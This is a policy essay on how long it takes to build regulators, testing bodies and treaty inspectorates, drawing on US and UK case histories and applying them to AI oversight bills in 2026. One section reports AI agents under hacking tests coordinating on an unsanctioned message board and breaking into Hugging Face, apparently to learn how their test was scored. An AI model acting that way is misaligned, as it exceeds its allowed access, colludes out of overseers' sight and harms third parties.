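# How long it takes to build regulatory agencies, testing bodies and international inspectorates, and what this means for AI

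## What counts as lead time, and when an agency becomes effective

Governments that want to keep a technology safe usually give the job to an institution, which may license the technology, test it, write technical standards for it or inspect it under a treaty. First, somebody has to pass a law or negotiate a treaty, find the money, and hire and train people who understand the technology. Those people then need practice at the work. An institution's *lead time* is the time from a serious decision or proposal to create it until it performs its task effectively. This commonly takes several years, and two people who study the same agency can disagree about its lead time by a decade or more, mostly because they choose different events as the end point.

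The question is urgent for artificial intelligence (AI) in late 2026 because the technology changes within months while governments are still setting up the bodies that will oversee it. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that AI systems at some leading companies already write most of the code for their successors. They argue that recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting lawful powers takes years, so a government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will probably start too late. The strength of this argument depends on how many years this work takes and which of those years a determined government could save.

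### Four kinds of institution

A *regulator* decides what firms may do and acts against those that break its rules. The National Audit Office's *Principles of effective regulation* (2021), a guide from the UK's public spending auditor, lists licensing, inspection and enforcement as typical functions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, does all three. A *government testing body*, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, employs specialists to measure what a technology can do and how it fails, but it usually has no power to forbid anything.

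*Standards bodies* bring engineers, firms and officials together in committees to agree on technical specifications, such as how to test a pressure vessel. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization. Their standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. *Treaty inspectorates* send inspectors into countries to check that governments are keeping an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, accounts for nuclear material and looks for signs that a state has diverted some of it to weapons.

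*Effectiveness* is the ability to find serious problems, decide what to do about them in time, and get others to comply with the decision. How a body gets compliance depends on what kind of body it is. A regulator can withdraw a licence, while a testing body has to persuade a developer to fix a fault or a regulator to act on it. A standards committee relies on firms to follow its standards. An international inspectorate can do little more than report a violation to its member states, which then have to respond.

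### From proposal to effectiveness

Lead time has six stages: proposal, mandate, opening, staffing, first decisions and effectiveness. The *mandate* is the set of tasks and powers that a law, treaty or executive decision gives the institution, and getting one can take a long time even with little opposition. In the 2024 Seoul Declaration, Germany committed to supporting the development of AI safety institutes. On 8 June 2026, about two years later, its National Security Council decided to found a German one, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026). The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. Treaties bring a further delay, because states must ratify what their diplomats have agreed. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon,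 Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

The *opening date* is the day on which the institution legally exists or begins work. It is a poor measure of readiness. In the Public Service Commission's briefing *Establishment of the Ministry for Regulation*, New Zealand officials planned for the ministry to exist in law from 1 March 2024, but warned that setting everything up would take "a number of months".

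Staffing covers hiring and training, up to *qualification*, the point at which a new inspector or reviewer may act without supervision. Only then can the body make its first decisions in its own right, which may be a licence, a test report, a published standard or an inspection finding. Planners tend to underestimate the time between these first decisions and effectiveness. People with experience of reform programmes at regulators told the Food Standards Agency, the UK's food regulator, that timetables are often too optimistic, especially about how long it takes to change the way staff think. One of them would have added a further phase just to embed the change.

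### Why the stages do not simply add up

Some of these stages can overlap, so adding up their durations overstates the lead time. The minimum is set by the *critical path*, the chain of steps that cannot run in parallel. Suppose, for example, that a government decides in month 0 to create a body that will license a new kind of industrial plant.

| Step | Cannot start until | Length | Finished in month |
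|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the law and open the agency | the government decides | 12 months | 12 |
| Hire the first reviewers | the agency opens | 9 months | 21 |
| Train them to qualification | they have joined | 18 months | 39 |
| Write the licensing rules, with staff on loan | the agency opens | 15 months | 27 |
| Build a test laboratory | the agency opens | 20 months | 32 |
| Review the first application | reviewers, rules and laboratory are ready | 21 months | 60 |

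The steps add up to 95 months, or nearly eight years, but the agency grants its first licence after five years because some of them overlap. The critical path consists of the law, the hiring, the training and the review. Writing the rules twice as fast would save no time, since the reviewers would still be in training when the rules were finished. Cutting ten months from the training would save only seven, because the review would then have to wait for the laboratory, which is not ready until month 32.

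Governments can shorten such a path by starting work before an agency is legally established. *Public Bodies* (2006), a UK government manual for civil servants, had a section on "shadow" bodies, which plan and recruit while the permanent body awaits its legal basis. If the invented agency had begun hiring reviewers six months before it opened, the first licence would have come in month 54. The Cabinet Office's *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)* (2024), which replaced the older guidance, tells departments to start appointing the chair and board early because the appointees will want to change the plans. A temporary body called a *preparatory commission* does similar work for treaty organisations, building the organisation before the treaty takes effect.

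More effort or money hardly speeds up other steps. New UK bodies that need a statute must compete for parliamentary time, and the Cabinet Office warns that the responsible committee usually receives about twice as many bids as it has slots, and that a late bid delays the rest of the programme. In rule-making, extra staff could draft a rule faster but could not shorten the period for public comment. The Missouri Department of Agriculture's *Typical Timeline for Rulemaking* gives 166 to 269 days for an ordinary state rule, with each step completed before the next begins. The Texas Workforce Commission (2024), a state labour agency, allows 234 days for a standard rule, or 171 if the public sends no comments and the text needs no changes, and describes some of the remaining intervals as "fixed and inflexible".

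### One agency, three lead times

The invented agency opened after one year and granted its first licence after five. Suppose that reviews then ran late, experienced staff left for industry, and inspectors learned of most faults only after accidents. In year twenty, for the first time, an inspector found a dangerous defect that the operator had missed and ordered a shutdown before anyone was hurt. A minister who wants credit for quick action could truthfully say that the agency took one year to build, the firm that held the first licence would say five, and an accident investigator would say twenty. The investigator's answer is closest to the definition of lead time, though it may overstate it if the agency could have caught such a defect earlier but none arose.

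The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shows how long it can take to finish setting up an agency after it opens. DHS opened in March 2003 as a merger of 22 agencies, and that year GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put "implementing and transforming" the department on its list of high-risk government programmes. GAO (2007) judged its progress against earlier research on mergers, which had found that successful transformations of large organisations can take at least five to seven years. GAO did not narrow the listing to management functions until 2013, when the department had fully or mostly achieved just eight of the 31 management outcomes GAO was tracking, according to Government Executive (2013). DHS's *GAO High-Risk Management* acknowledges that in 2015 GAO still saw work to do on making the department a cohesive organisation. A merger on that scale is a poor guide to how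 long a small laboratory needs. The UK reviews a new public body 18 to 24 months after it starts operating, which may well be before there is much performance to review.

The same confusion affects plans modeled on old institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency similar to the IAEA, and notes that the IAEA was by then 67 years old. The paper does not expect such a regime immediately and recommends incremental steps. If a government copied the IAEA's statute tomorrow, the new agency would have the IAEA's current powers but none of its experience.

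### Milestones that an outsider can check

Whether an agency is effective is a judgement, so it helps to define the word by events that an outsider can date. The earliest useful event is the day the first staff qualify. Headcount is easier to find but misleading, because it includes trainees who cannot yet sign anything. But having qualified staff is only weak evidence that anyone listens to them.

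A better sign of authority is the first refusal or enforcement action that its target obeys. For a testing body, the equivalent would be a developer delaying or changing a product because of a test result. An absence of refusals is harder to interpret, because the regulator may have been captured by its industry, or its firms may correct their mistakes when asked. Marver Bernstein, a Princeton political scientist, compared seven US regulatory programmes in 1961 and found that one, the National Institutes of Health's licensing of vaccines and serums, had produced little or no litigation and worked largely through discussion with the firms.

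The next milestone is timeliness, the share of cases that the agency decides by its own deadline, over several years and at a normal workload. This is the easiest milestone to measure but also the easiest to abuse, because an agency can meet every deadline by approving whatever arrives. Bernstein, in *The Regulatory Process*, complained that people usually judged regulators by such things as average processing time and neglected the regulators' effect on the industry and on the goals of policy.

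The most important milestone is a record of serious faults found before they do harm, but it is also the hardest to establish. Bernstein observed that the link between what an agency does and the condition of its industry may be extremely hard to prove, and that the goals of regulation tend to be vaguest where controversy is greatest. Ten years without an accident might be due to good inspectors, careful firms or luck. More specific evidence would be faults that the agency discovered first, that the firm had not reported, and that the firm then fixed. Even mature regulators find this kind of self-assessment awkward. The National Audit Office's *When regulation affects everything from education to transport* lists how regulators know whether they are doing a good job among their recurring problems.

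An agency that has passed all four milestones can fairly be called effective, at least for the technology it was built to judge. It can later become ineffective if its experts leave or the technology changes.

### What past cases can and cannot tell

Most knowledge of lead times comes from a few case histories. The Institute for Government's *How to set up a public body* draws ten lessons for ministers from interviews about six UK bodies. The best-documented technical regulators are mostly American, and some of their slowness may be due to American law, so a country with different courts might move faster. Legal Planet's *The slow pace of rulemaking* (2016) recounts a long-standing complaint among American scholars that courts demand ever more detailed analysis behind each rule and that agencies compile enormous records to satisfy them.

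Case histories also over-represent agencies that survive. The Institute for Government found that the UK government abolished its Independent Commission on Civil Aviation Noise within three years because politicians, officials and the body's leaders never agreed on its purpose. The Trade Remedies Authority lost some of its power to bind the government two years after its launch, when new ministers cared less about the idea behind it. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) says the government dismantled and repurposed the US AI Safety Institute within eighteen months. Bodies that end like this never become effective, so averaging only the survivors makes success look quicker and more likely than it is.

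When accidents fall after an agency opens, there is also no control group to show whether they would have fallen anyway. Wallsten's account of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, has the same problem. He credits RAND and its associates with some fifteen years of work that gave nuclear strategy its basic concepts, such as deterrence and second-strike capability, but concedes that nobody will ever know whether those ideas would have emerged without RAND.

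The most serious limitation of the historical evidence is that it does not prove slow work had to be slow. Legal Planet reports that US rules with large economic effects took almost five years when they involved both an early call for comments and an analysis of the burden on small firms, but it could not determine whether technical difficulty or procedure caused the delay. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* cautions against arguing from anecdotes about slow rules. The same kind of task can also take very different amounts of time. In trade talks, Cihon and colleagues note, 19 countries agreed to a 26% tariff cut in eight months in 1947, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to agree to a 38% cut.

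Lead time also depends on urgency. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) maintains that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. If so, much of the historical record shows governments that were in no hurry. The Kyoto Protocol took eight years to enter into force largely for this reason, and states could have shortened the wait by ratifying sooner. The months a new reviewer spends learning the work are harder to shorten, even in a crisis.

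## How a mandate is won: after a disaster or in anticipation

An agency cannot start work without a mandate, and it is hard to predict how long a legislature will take to grant one. A bill may sit in committee for years and then become law within months of a disaster. Advocates of regulation must therefore choose between preparing a proposal to use after the next disaster and trying to get a law passed before one happens.

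### Why a disaster helps a bill to pass

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard explanation in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains that Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for politicians' attention. In the policy stream, officials and outside experts develop solutions, often before anyone in power wants them. The political stream includes elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. A *policy window* is a short period in which the three streams can be joined, usually by a "policy entrepreneur" who has spent years promoting a favoured solution.

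Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that a solution may have to exist before a problem becomes urgent, because politicians may turn to another problem before anyone has had time to consider options from scratch. They add that most opportunities to change policy pass unused.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied what he called *focusing events*. These are sudden and rare, they cause harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. The harm falls on an identifiable place or group, so reformers can point to its victims. Congress passed an aviation security law ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Birkland found that earlier incidents had already brought many of the law's ideas into discussion.

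The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than to test, because any law's passage can be attributed to an open window and any failure to a window that closed too soon. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge complaints that researchers have not defined or measured its main concepts consistently. One test is whether laws follow disasters sooner when a proposal already exists, as they should if preparation matters.

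### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In the early 1930s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforced a 1906 law that did not require firms to test new drugs for safety. In late March 1933 officials and academic advisers, including the law professor David Cavers, began drafting a replacement. Cavers later told the story in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill on 12 June 1933. It then stalled for four years, mostly in committee, while drug makers fought the FDA's power to seize a suspect product in many places at once and the Federal Trade Commission fought to keep control of advertising.

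In September 1937 a Tennessee firm began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections. The firm's chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the firm had checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 71 adults and 34 children (The Scientist, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*). The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists, and they and others recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The agency could legally seize the drug only because it was misnamed, since an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one did not.

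President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known. Cavers thought the disaster quite possible even if Congress had already passed any of the earlier versions of the bill, which had been pending since 1933, although the FDA would have had a better legal basis for seizing the drug. Those versions lacked the clause that dealt with the problem. Late in 1937 Copeland introduced a separate bill that barred a new drug from sale until the government had found that it was not unsafe. The Senate passed it in May 1938 without debate, and a similar House proposal became part of the main bill. In 1933 Cavers's group had left the FDA's policing role unchanged, and he believed that a broad licensing system would have been politically impossible.

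The deaths did little to settle the older disputes. In March 1938 Congress left the regulation of advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, as the FDA's opponents wanted. Apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residues, persuaded a House committee to make the FDA's regulations easier to challenge in court. The final law kept a milder version of that provision.

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the 1938 Act to examine what scholars call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry forces politicians to regulate. They complain that this belief is so widespread that hardly anyone has examined it, and *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) quotes the passage. Carpenter and Sin also point out that when a law follows a crisis, the order of events does not show that the crisis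 caused the law.

Cavers's account gives good reason for their caution. He wrote that the public knew little or nothing of what Congress was doing, and that the *New York Times* had put the bill on its front page only once, in 1935, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The deaths were widely reported, so public anger may still have mattered. But officials also used the deaths to argue for a new law. Walter Campbell, who led the FDA, said publicly that the weak existing law had contributed to the disaster and that only a comprehensive new one would prevent others. Cavers, who admitted he was a biased judge, also wrote that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. The Elixir deaths probably brought the law forward by an unknown number of months, and they are almost certainly the reason it included the new-drug clause.

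### Three collisions and the Federal Aviation Act

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where controllers did not keep aircraft apart. All 128 people on board were killed. The government already knew that air traffic was outgrowing the control system. A study group had called for long-range planning in December 1955, and in February 1956 President Eisenhower had asked Edward Curtis, a business executive and former air force general, to prepare a plan. But nobody had a finished design for a new agency when the airliners collided.

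Curtis delivered a report in May 1957 recommending an independent aviation agency, and that August Congress set up a temporary board to modernise air traffic control. On 21 April 1958 an Air Force jet collided with an airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. On 20 May another military jet collided with an airliner over Maryland, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for an independent agency the next day, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August.

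These cases are comparable because the country, the president and the type of accident were the same. The deadliest collision came before Curtis's plan, and the law took almost 26 months. After the plan, a law followed the two smaller collisions in about four months. Preparation could explain the difference, but three collisions in two years are also more alarming than one, and the 1958 accidents involved military jets, which strengthened the case for putting all air traffic under one authority.

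### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961. His main concern was high prices, though the bill also required firms to prove that their drugs worked. By June 1962 a Senate committee had weakened it considerably.

Thalidomide was a sedative that pregnant women took in Europe and elsewhere. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, many of whom died in infancy. The United States had few cases because Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer handling its application, never approved the drug (Hooper and Henderson, *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, 2024). The *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed the drug amendments on 10 October.

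The new law did much more than respond to thalidomide. Under the 1938 rules, a firm could sell a drug after submitting safety data unless the FDA objected. From 1962, the FDA had to approve a drug before it could be sold, and had to judge whether it was effective as well as safe. *New Rules for New Drugs* points out that efficacy had not been an issue with thalidomide. The efficacy requirement came from Kefauver's bill, whose proposals on drug prices were dropped.

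### How much preparation explains

Each timeline below starts with the oldest bill or official plan before the event, except the one for thalidomide, which starts when the American press took up the story.

| Event | Preparation before the event | From event to law |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir deaths, autumn 1937 | A bill, for 4 years and 3 months | About 8 months |
| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | A study group's report, for 6 months, but no design for an agency | Almost 26 months |
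| Collisions of April and May 1958 | Curtis's plan, for 11 months | About 4 months |
| Thalidomide reports, July 1962 | A bill, for 15 months | Under 3 months |

These cases fit the claim that a crisis speeds up legislation when the groundwork exists. They do not show that the groundwork is necessary, because every disaster in the table ended in a law. Balleisen and colleagues, who also chose cases where regulation followed, mention mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps produced no significant regulatory change. American politicians have drafted many gun laws, so a ready bill is not enough if the opposition is strong and united.

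The Elixir case also shows that groundwork can help even when it doesn't include the most important clause. Congress could add the new-drug provision quickly because it already had a bill to attach it to, sponsors who knew the subject and an agency that could explain what had gone wrong. Without these, the provision might have waited years for a hearing, even if it had been drafted in a few weeks.

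Poor preparation can also cause delay. Cavers's group hurried to introduce its bill before a special session of Congress ended, and it consulted the food and drug industries without showing them a draft. Cavers later thought this had aroused lasting suspicion, and that the bill would have made better progress if the group had waited and circulated the text.

### Embryo research in Britain, regulated without a disaster

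The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. Nobody had been harmed, but scientists now had living human embryos outside the body, and no law governed what they could do with them. In July 1982 the British government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Two years later the committee recommended a statutory body to license fertility clinics and embryo research, and a ban on keeping embryos for research beyond 14 days after fertilisation.

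Parliament did not act on this for six years. The delay put the scientists' research at risk. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, and the bill failed only because its supporters ran out of parliamentary time. That year the Medical Research Council, which funded much of the research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. Its members, who included people from outside science and medicine, visited clinics, reviewed research projects and published guidelines. The authority could refuse or withdraw a licence but had no legal power to close a clinic.

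Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990, and the statutory authority began licensing on 1 August 1991, nine years after Warnock's appointment. It took over from a body that had inspected the same clinics and laboratories for six years, so it started with some knowledge of what an inspector should look for.

### What each route costs

Getting a law took longer in anticipation than after a disaster. More than eight years passed between Warnock's appointment and the 1990 Act. Of the American drug bills, one took five years from introduction to signature and the other took 18 months, and the aviation agency took two and a half years from Curtis's appointment. But the British had a working licensing body within about a year of Warnock's report, while the FDA had no power to check new drugs before sale until after the Elixir deaths. The disaster route also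 involves waiting an unpredictable time until people are harmed.

Disasters seem to produce broader powers, since opponents find it harder to resist a strong bill while the victims are in the news. The 1962 amendments are the clearest example. Britain's anticipatory law was strict, with criminal penalties for unlicensed work, but it covered a single field of medicine and research. Its supporters had to win over members of Parliament who had voted for a ban. The 14-day limit helped because anyone could understand it and an inspector could check it.

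There is more dispute about which route leads to better design. Hooper and Henderson argue that myths about the FDA's part in the thalidomide story have led the agency to obstruct beneficial drugs for decades. Ballentine, writing in the FDA's own magazine, credits the new-drug clause of 1938 with saving the country from a thalidomide disaster. Both could be right, since the powers that kept thalidomide off the market date from 1938 and Hooper and Henderson's complaint is largely about what the FDA did after 1962. A law passed after a disaster tends to contain whatever its sponsors had ready, including parts that would not have prevented the disaster. The British had time to try out their rules before making them law, though one case is not enough to show that other governments would use a delay so well. Balleisen and colleagues cite another example of regulation without a crisis, the US programme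 against acid rain in the Clean Air Act of 1990.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in an August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It killed nobody, but it otherwise fits Birkland's definition well because it was sudden, had an identifiable victim and suggested that worse could follow.

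Congress had already done some groundwork. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft AI framework that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from the largest developers. Its sponsors had taken it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

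Other proposals responded directly to the break-in. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI models to the act and pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September. After the Elixir deaths, members of Congress had similarly drafted new-drug controls to fit the disaster, and a House committee added one version to the existing bill.

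Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In September President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government's AI testing centre had no permanent leader at the time. Britain's voluntary authority also lacked legal power, but it visited clinics and could refuse them a licence. Without similar checks, the pact is unlikely to give a future regulator much experience to build on.

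On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A lawsuit needs no new statute and may make developers more careful, but it does not create a body to inspect them. Diplomacy had produced less. In September the Associated Press reported that the United States and China each saw the other as the problem, and that any agreements on AI might be superficial, though possibly a start.

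It is too early to say that the break-in failed to produce a mandate. Less than five months had passed by early December, and the 1938 drug law passed about eight months after the Elixir deaths. But less groundwork had been laid than in most of the earlier cases, since Obernolte and Trahan's draft was only weeks old in July and a safety group had already complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, as Copeland did twice before the Elixir deaths.

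## Extending an existing agency or creating a new one

A bill that gives the government new powers over a technology must name an institution to use them. An existing agency already has a legal identity, a payroll and offices, and perhaps inspectors with a right to enter the relevant buildings. But it has other work, and its staff may know little about the new technology.

### Five places to put a new task

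The least disruptive choice is to add the task to an existing regulator, which can start at once if its powers already cover the product, but often they don't. A drug regulator's power to inspect medicine factories, for example, doesn't allow it to enter a company that trains AI models. The new task also has to compete with the old ones for money and the attention of the agency's head.

A government can instead place a new unit inside a department. The unit uses the department's lawyers, payroll and buildings while it hires specialists, and it may not need a statute if it only tests or advises. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, exists within the Commerce Department by decision of the Commerce Secretary, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A later secretary could close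 such a unit just as easily, and the unit usually has to pay its experts on the department's pay scale.

A merged agency can act on its first day because it inherits staff and legal powers. Its managers then have to reconcile different pay systems, computer systems and working habits while the ordinary work continues. Splitting an agency makes sense when its jobs conflict, as they did at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up. The regulatory half keeps its inspectors and their rights of entry, but also their old culture.

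A new body can choose its own structure and culture, but it has to acquire everything else it needs. In *Foundations for the future*, Stix (2021) suggests that founding one may still be quicker and cheaper than changing an old one, which takes time and political goodwill. She also observes that governments often use existing institutions in unexpected situations because that is faster than developing new ones. Both claims are plausible. An existing agency is probably the better choice for an urgent task that resembles its current work, but a new body is probably better if the task would require the agency to change its purpose.

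### Four American start-ups

Most new agencies contain parts of old ones, and the amount they inherit largely explains how soon they open.

| Agency | How the government formed it | Law or plan | Opening date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Assembled it from existing programmes | 9 July 1970 | 2 December 1970 | Just under 5 months |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Merged 22 agencies | 25 November 2002 | 1 March 2003 | About 3 months |
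| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Founded a new body with transferred staff and powers | 21 July 2010 | 21 July 2011 | 12 months |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Renamed a DHS directorate and gave it statutory status | 16 November 2018 | 16 November 2018 | None |

The EPA had the most successful start of the four. President Nixon sent Congress a reorganisation plan that would take effect unless either chamber objected, a procedure that Congress let lapse in 1984. The plan moved the air, water, pesticide and radiation programmes of several departments into one agency. In its second week the EPA gave Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit 180 days to deal with their sewage pollution, using a power that one of its parts already had. It also inherited the Department of Agriculture's reluctance to cancel the registration of the insecticide DDT, and in January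 1971 a federal appeals court had to order the EPA to start the process. The agency banned almost all remaining uses in June 1972, 18 months after it opened.

DHS opened even faster, but its information technology and financial management were still on GAO's high-risk list in 2023. Congress had let the department design its own system for pay and working conditions, but unions sued and the courts blocked central parts of it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency also lost its independence in the merger. After the agency's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress restored some of its functions and limited the department's freedom to reorganise it again. Staff who were adjusting to a new department had less time to prepare for a hurricane, though the response might have been poor even without the merger.

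The CFPB had a year to prepare before it opened. A team at the Treasury built it while existing regulators continued to supervise banks, and Congress let it match the Federal Reserve's salaries and draw its budget from the Federal Reserve. It could examine large banks from the day it opened because other regulators had transferred that power and some of their staff to it. But it couldn't use its new powers over payday lenders and similar firms until it had a director, and Senate Republicans refused to confirm one. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray without a Senate vote in January 2012. The bureau announced its first enforcement action, against the bank Capital One, that July, 24 months after the law creating the bureau was passed. It issued its main mortgage rules six months later.

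CISA could open on the day the president signed the law because its staff, budget and leader were already in place. In January 2019 it ordered civilian agencies to protect their internet domain records, using a power the Department of Homeland Security already had. The internal reorganisation took much longer. CISA had planned to finish the last phase by December 2020, but GAO reported in March 2021 that it had completed only 37 of that phase's 94 tasks.

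An established agency can also be slow with a new regulatory task. In 2022 Congress told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a rule on which cyber incidents firms must report, and gave it about three and a half years to do so. Four years after the law passed, the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

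These four cases suggest that an institution can act soonest with the powers and staff it inherits. New powers came later in all four, and the CFPB, which received the most new authority, took the longest to open. Four cases are too few to show which type of host is best, and the agencies had very different jobs.

### Britain and the European Union

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government decided against creating an AI regulator and instead asked existing regulators of medicines, communications, finance, data protection and other fields to apply five principles within their current powers. This needed no new law, and the main regulators had published plans by about the end of April 2024. In February 2024 the government offered them £10 million to build up expertise, an amount the House of Commons science committee called clearly insufficient. No British regulator is responsible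 for a general-purpose model until someone uses it in a particular field, and AISI can only test it.

The European Union divided the work between a new unit inside the European Commission, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which enforce most of the other rules. The AI Act gave each of the 27 member states until 2 August 2025, a year after it entered into force, to name its authorities, and many were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission's consultations identified slow designation of national authorities, and of the bodies that check whether products comply, as a critical bottleneck. A state can't start recruiting for an authority with much confidence until it has named the authority and given it powers.

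In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. One reason was that member states were late in designating national authorities. Another was that the technical standards were not ready, and a single European regulator would have had to wait for those too. The Commission also proposed giving its AI Office more of the enforcement, including supervision of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and of systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model.

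The European Parliament asked for a single AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019. In 2021, Stix thought the EU might well found one within ten years. The Commission's proposal goes part of the way toward a single agency by extending a unit that already has staff rather than creating a new body.

### The American bills

In May 2023 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license powerful AI models. Later bills have mostly placed the work in an existing department. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, from December 2024, proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a White House nominee, as MeriTalk reported. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a mandatory testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push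 federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department has national laboratories and long experience with secret work, but also many other duties.

The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 followed the CISA model. According to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would have given CAISI a basis in law and a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) similarly called for a Center for AI Security and Innovation to be set up within 60 days of enactment, under an existing Commerce official.

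The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in July, instead created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and did not mention CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the office appears in a single line of the definitions. The bill transferred no staff to the office and gave it no appropriation or special hiring powers. The office's only dedicated income was a fee to cover the cost of registering developers. The choice of host also affects who handles a bill in Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent this one to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

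*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists three sets of rules that the new office would have had to complete within 180 days of enactment: minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, the licensing of private firms to check those developers, and the criteria for deciding when a change to a model is substantial. The office would have had to ask for public comment on each set. Texas gives its agencies more time than this for one standard rule, and they do not first have to find a head and hire people to write it.

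The private checks would have come later still. The largest developers would have had to retain a licensed verifier within a year of the day the office first licensed one that could take on the work, so the duty would never have begun if the office licensed nobody. If the office had met its deadline and issued a licence the same day, a developer could have waited until month 18 to sign a contract, and the first report might not have arrived until month 24.

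The Commerce Secretary, however, could have stopped a dangerous model from the day the bill became law. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable. The Secretary had to consult the Under Secretary but could act without their agreement. The government would therefore have had its strongest power well before it had staff who could judge when to use it.

By early December Congress had three main proposals to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released. SAFE would place government evaluators inside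 AI companies, while the other two rely on private verifiers.

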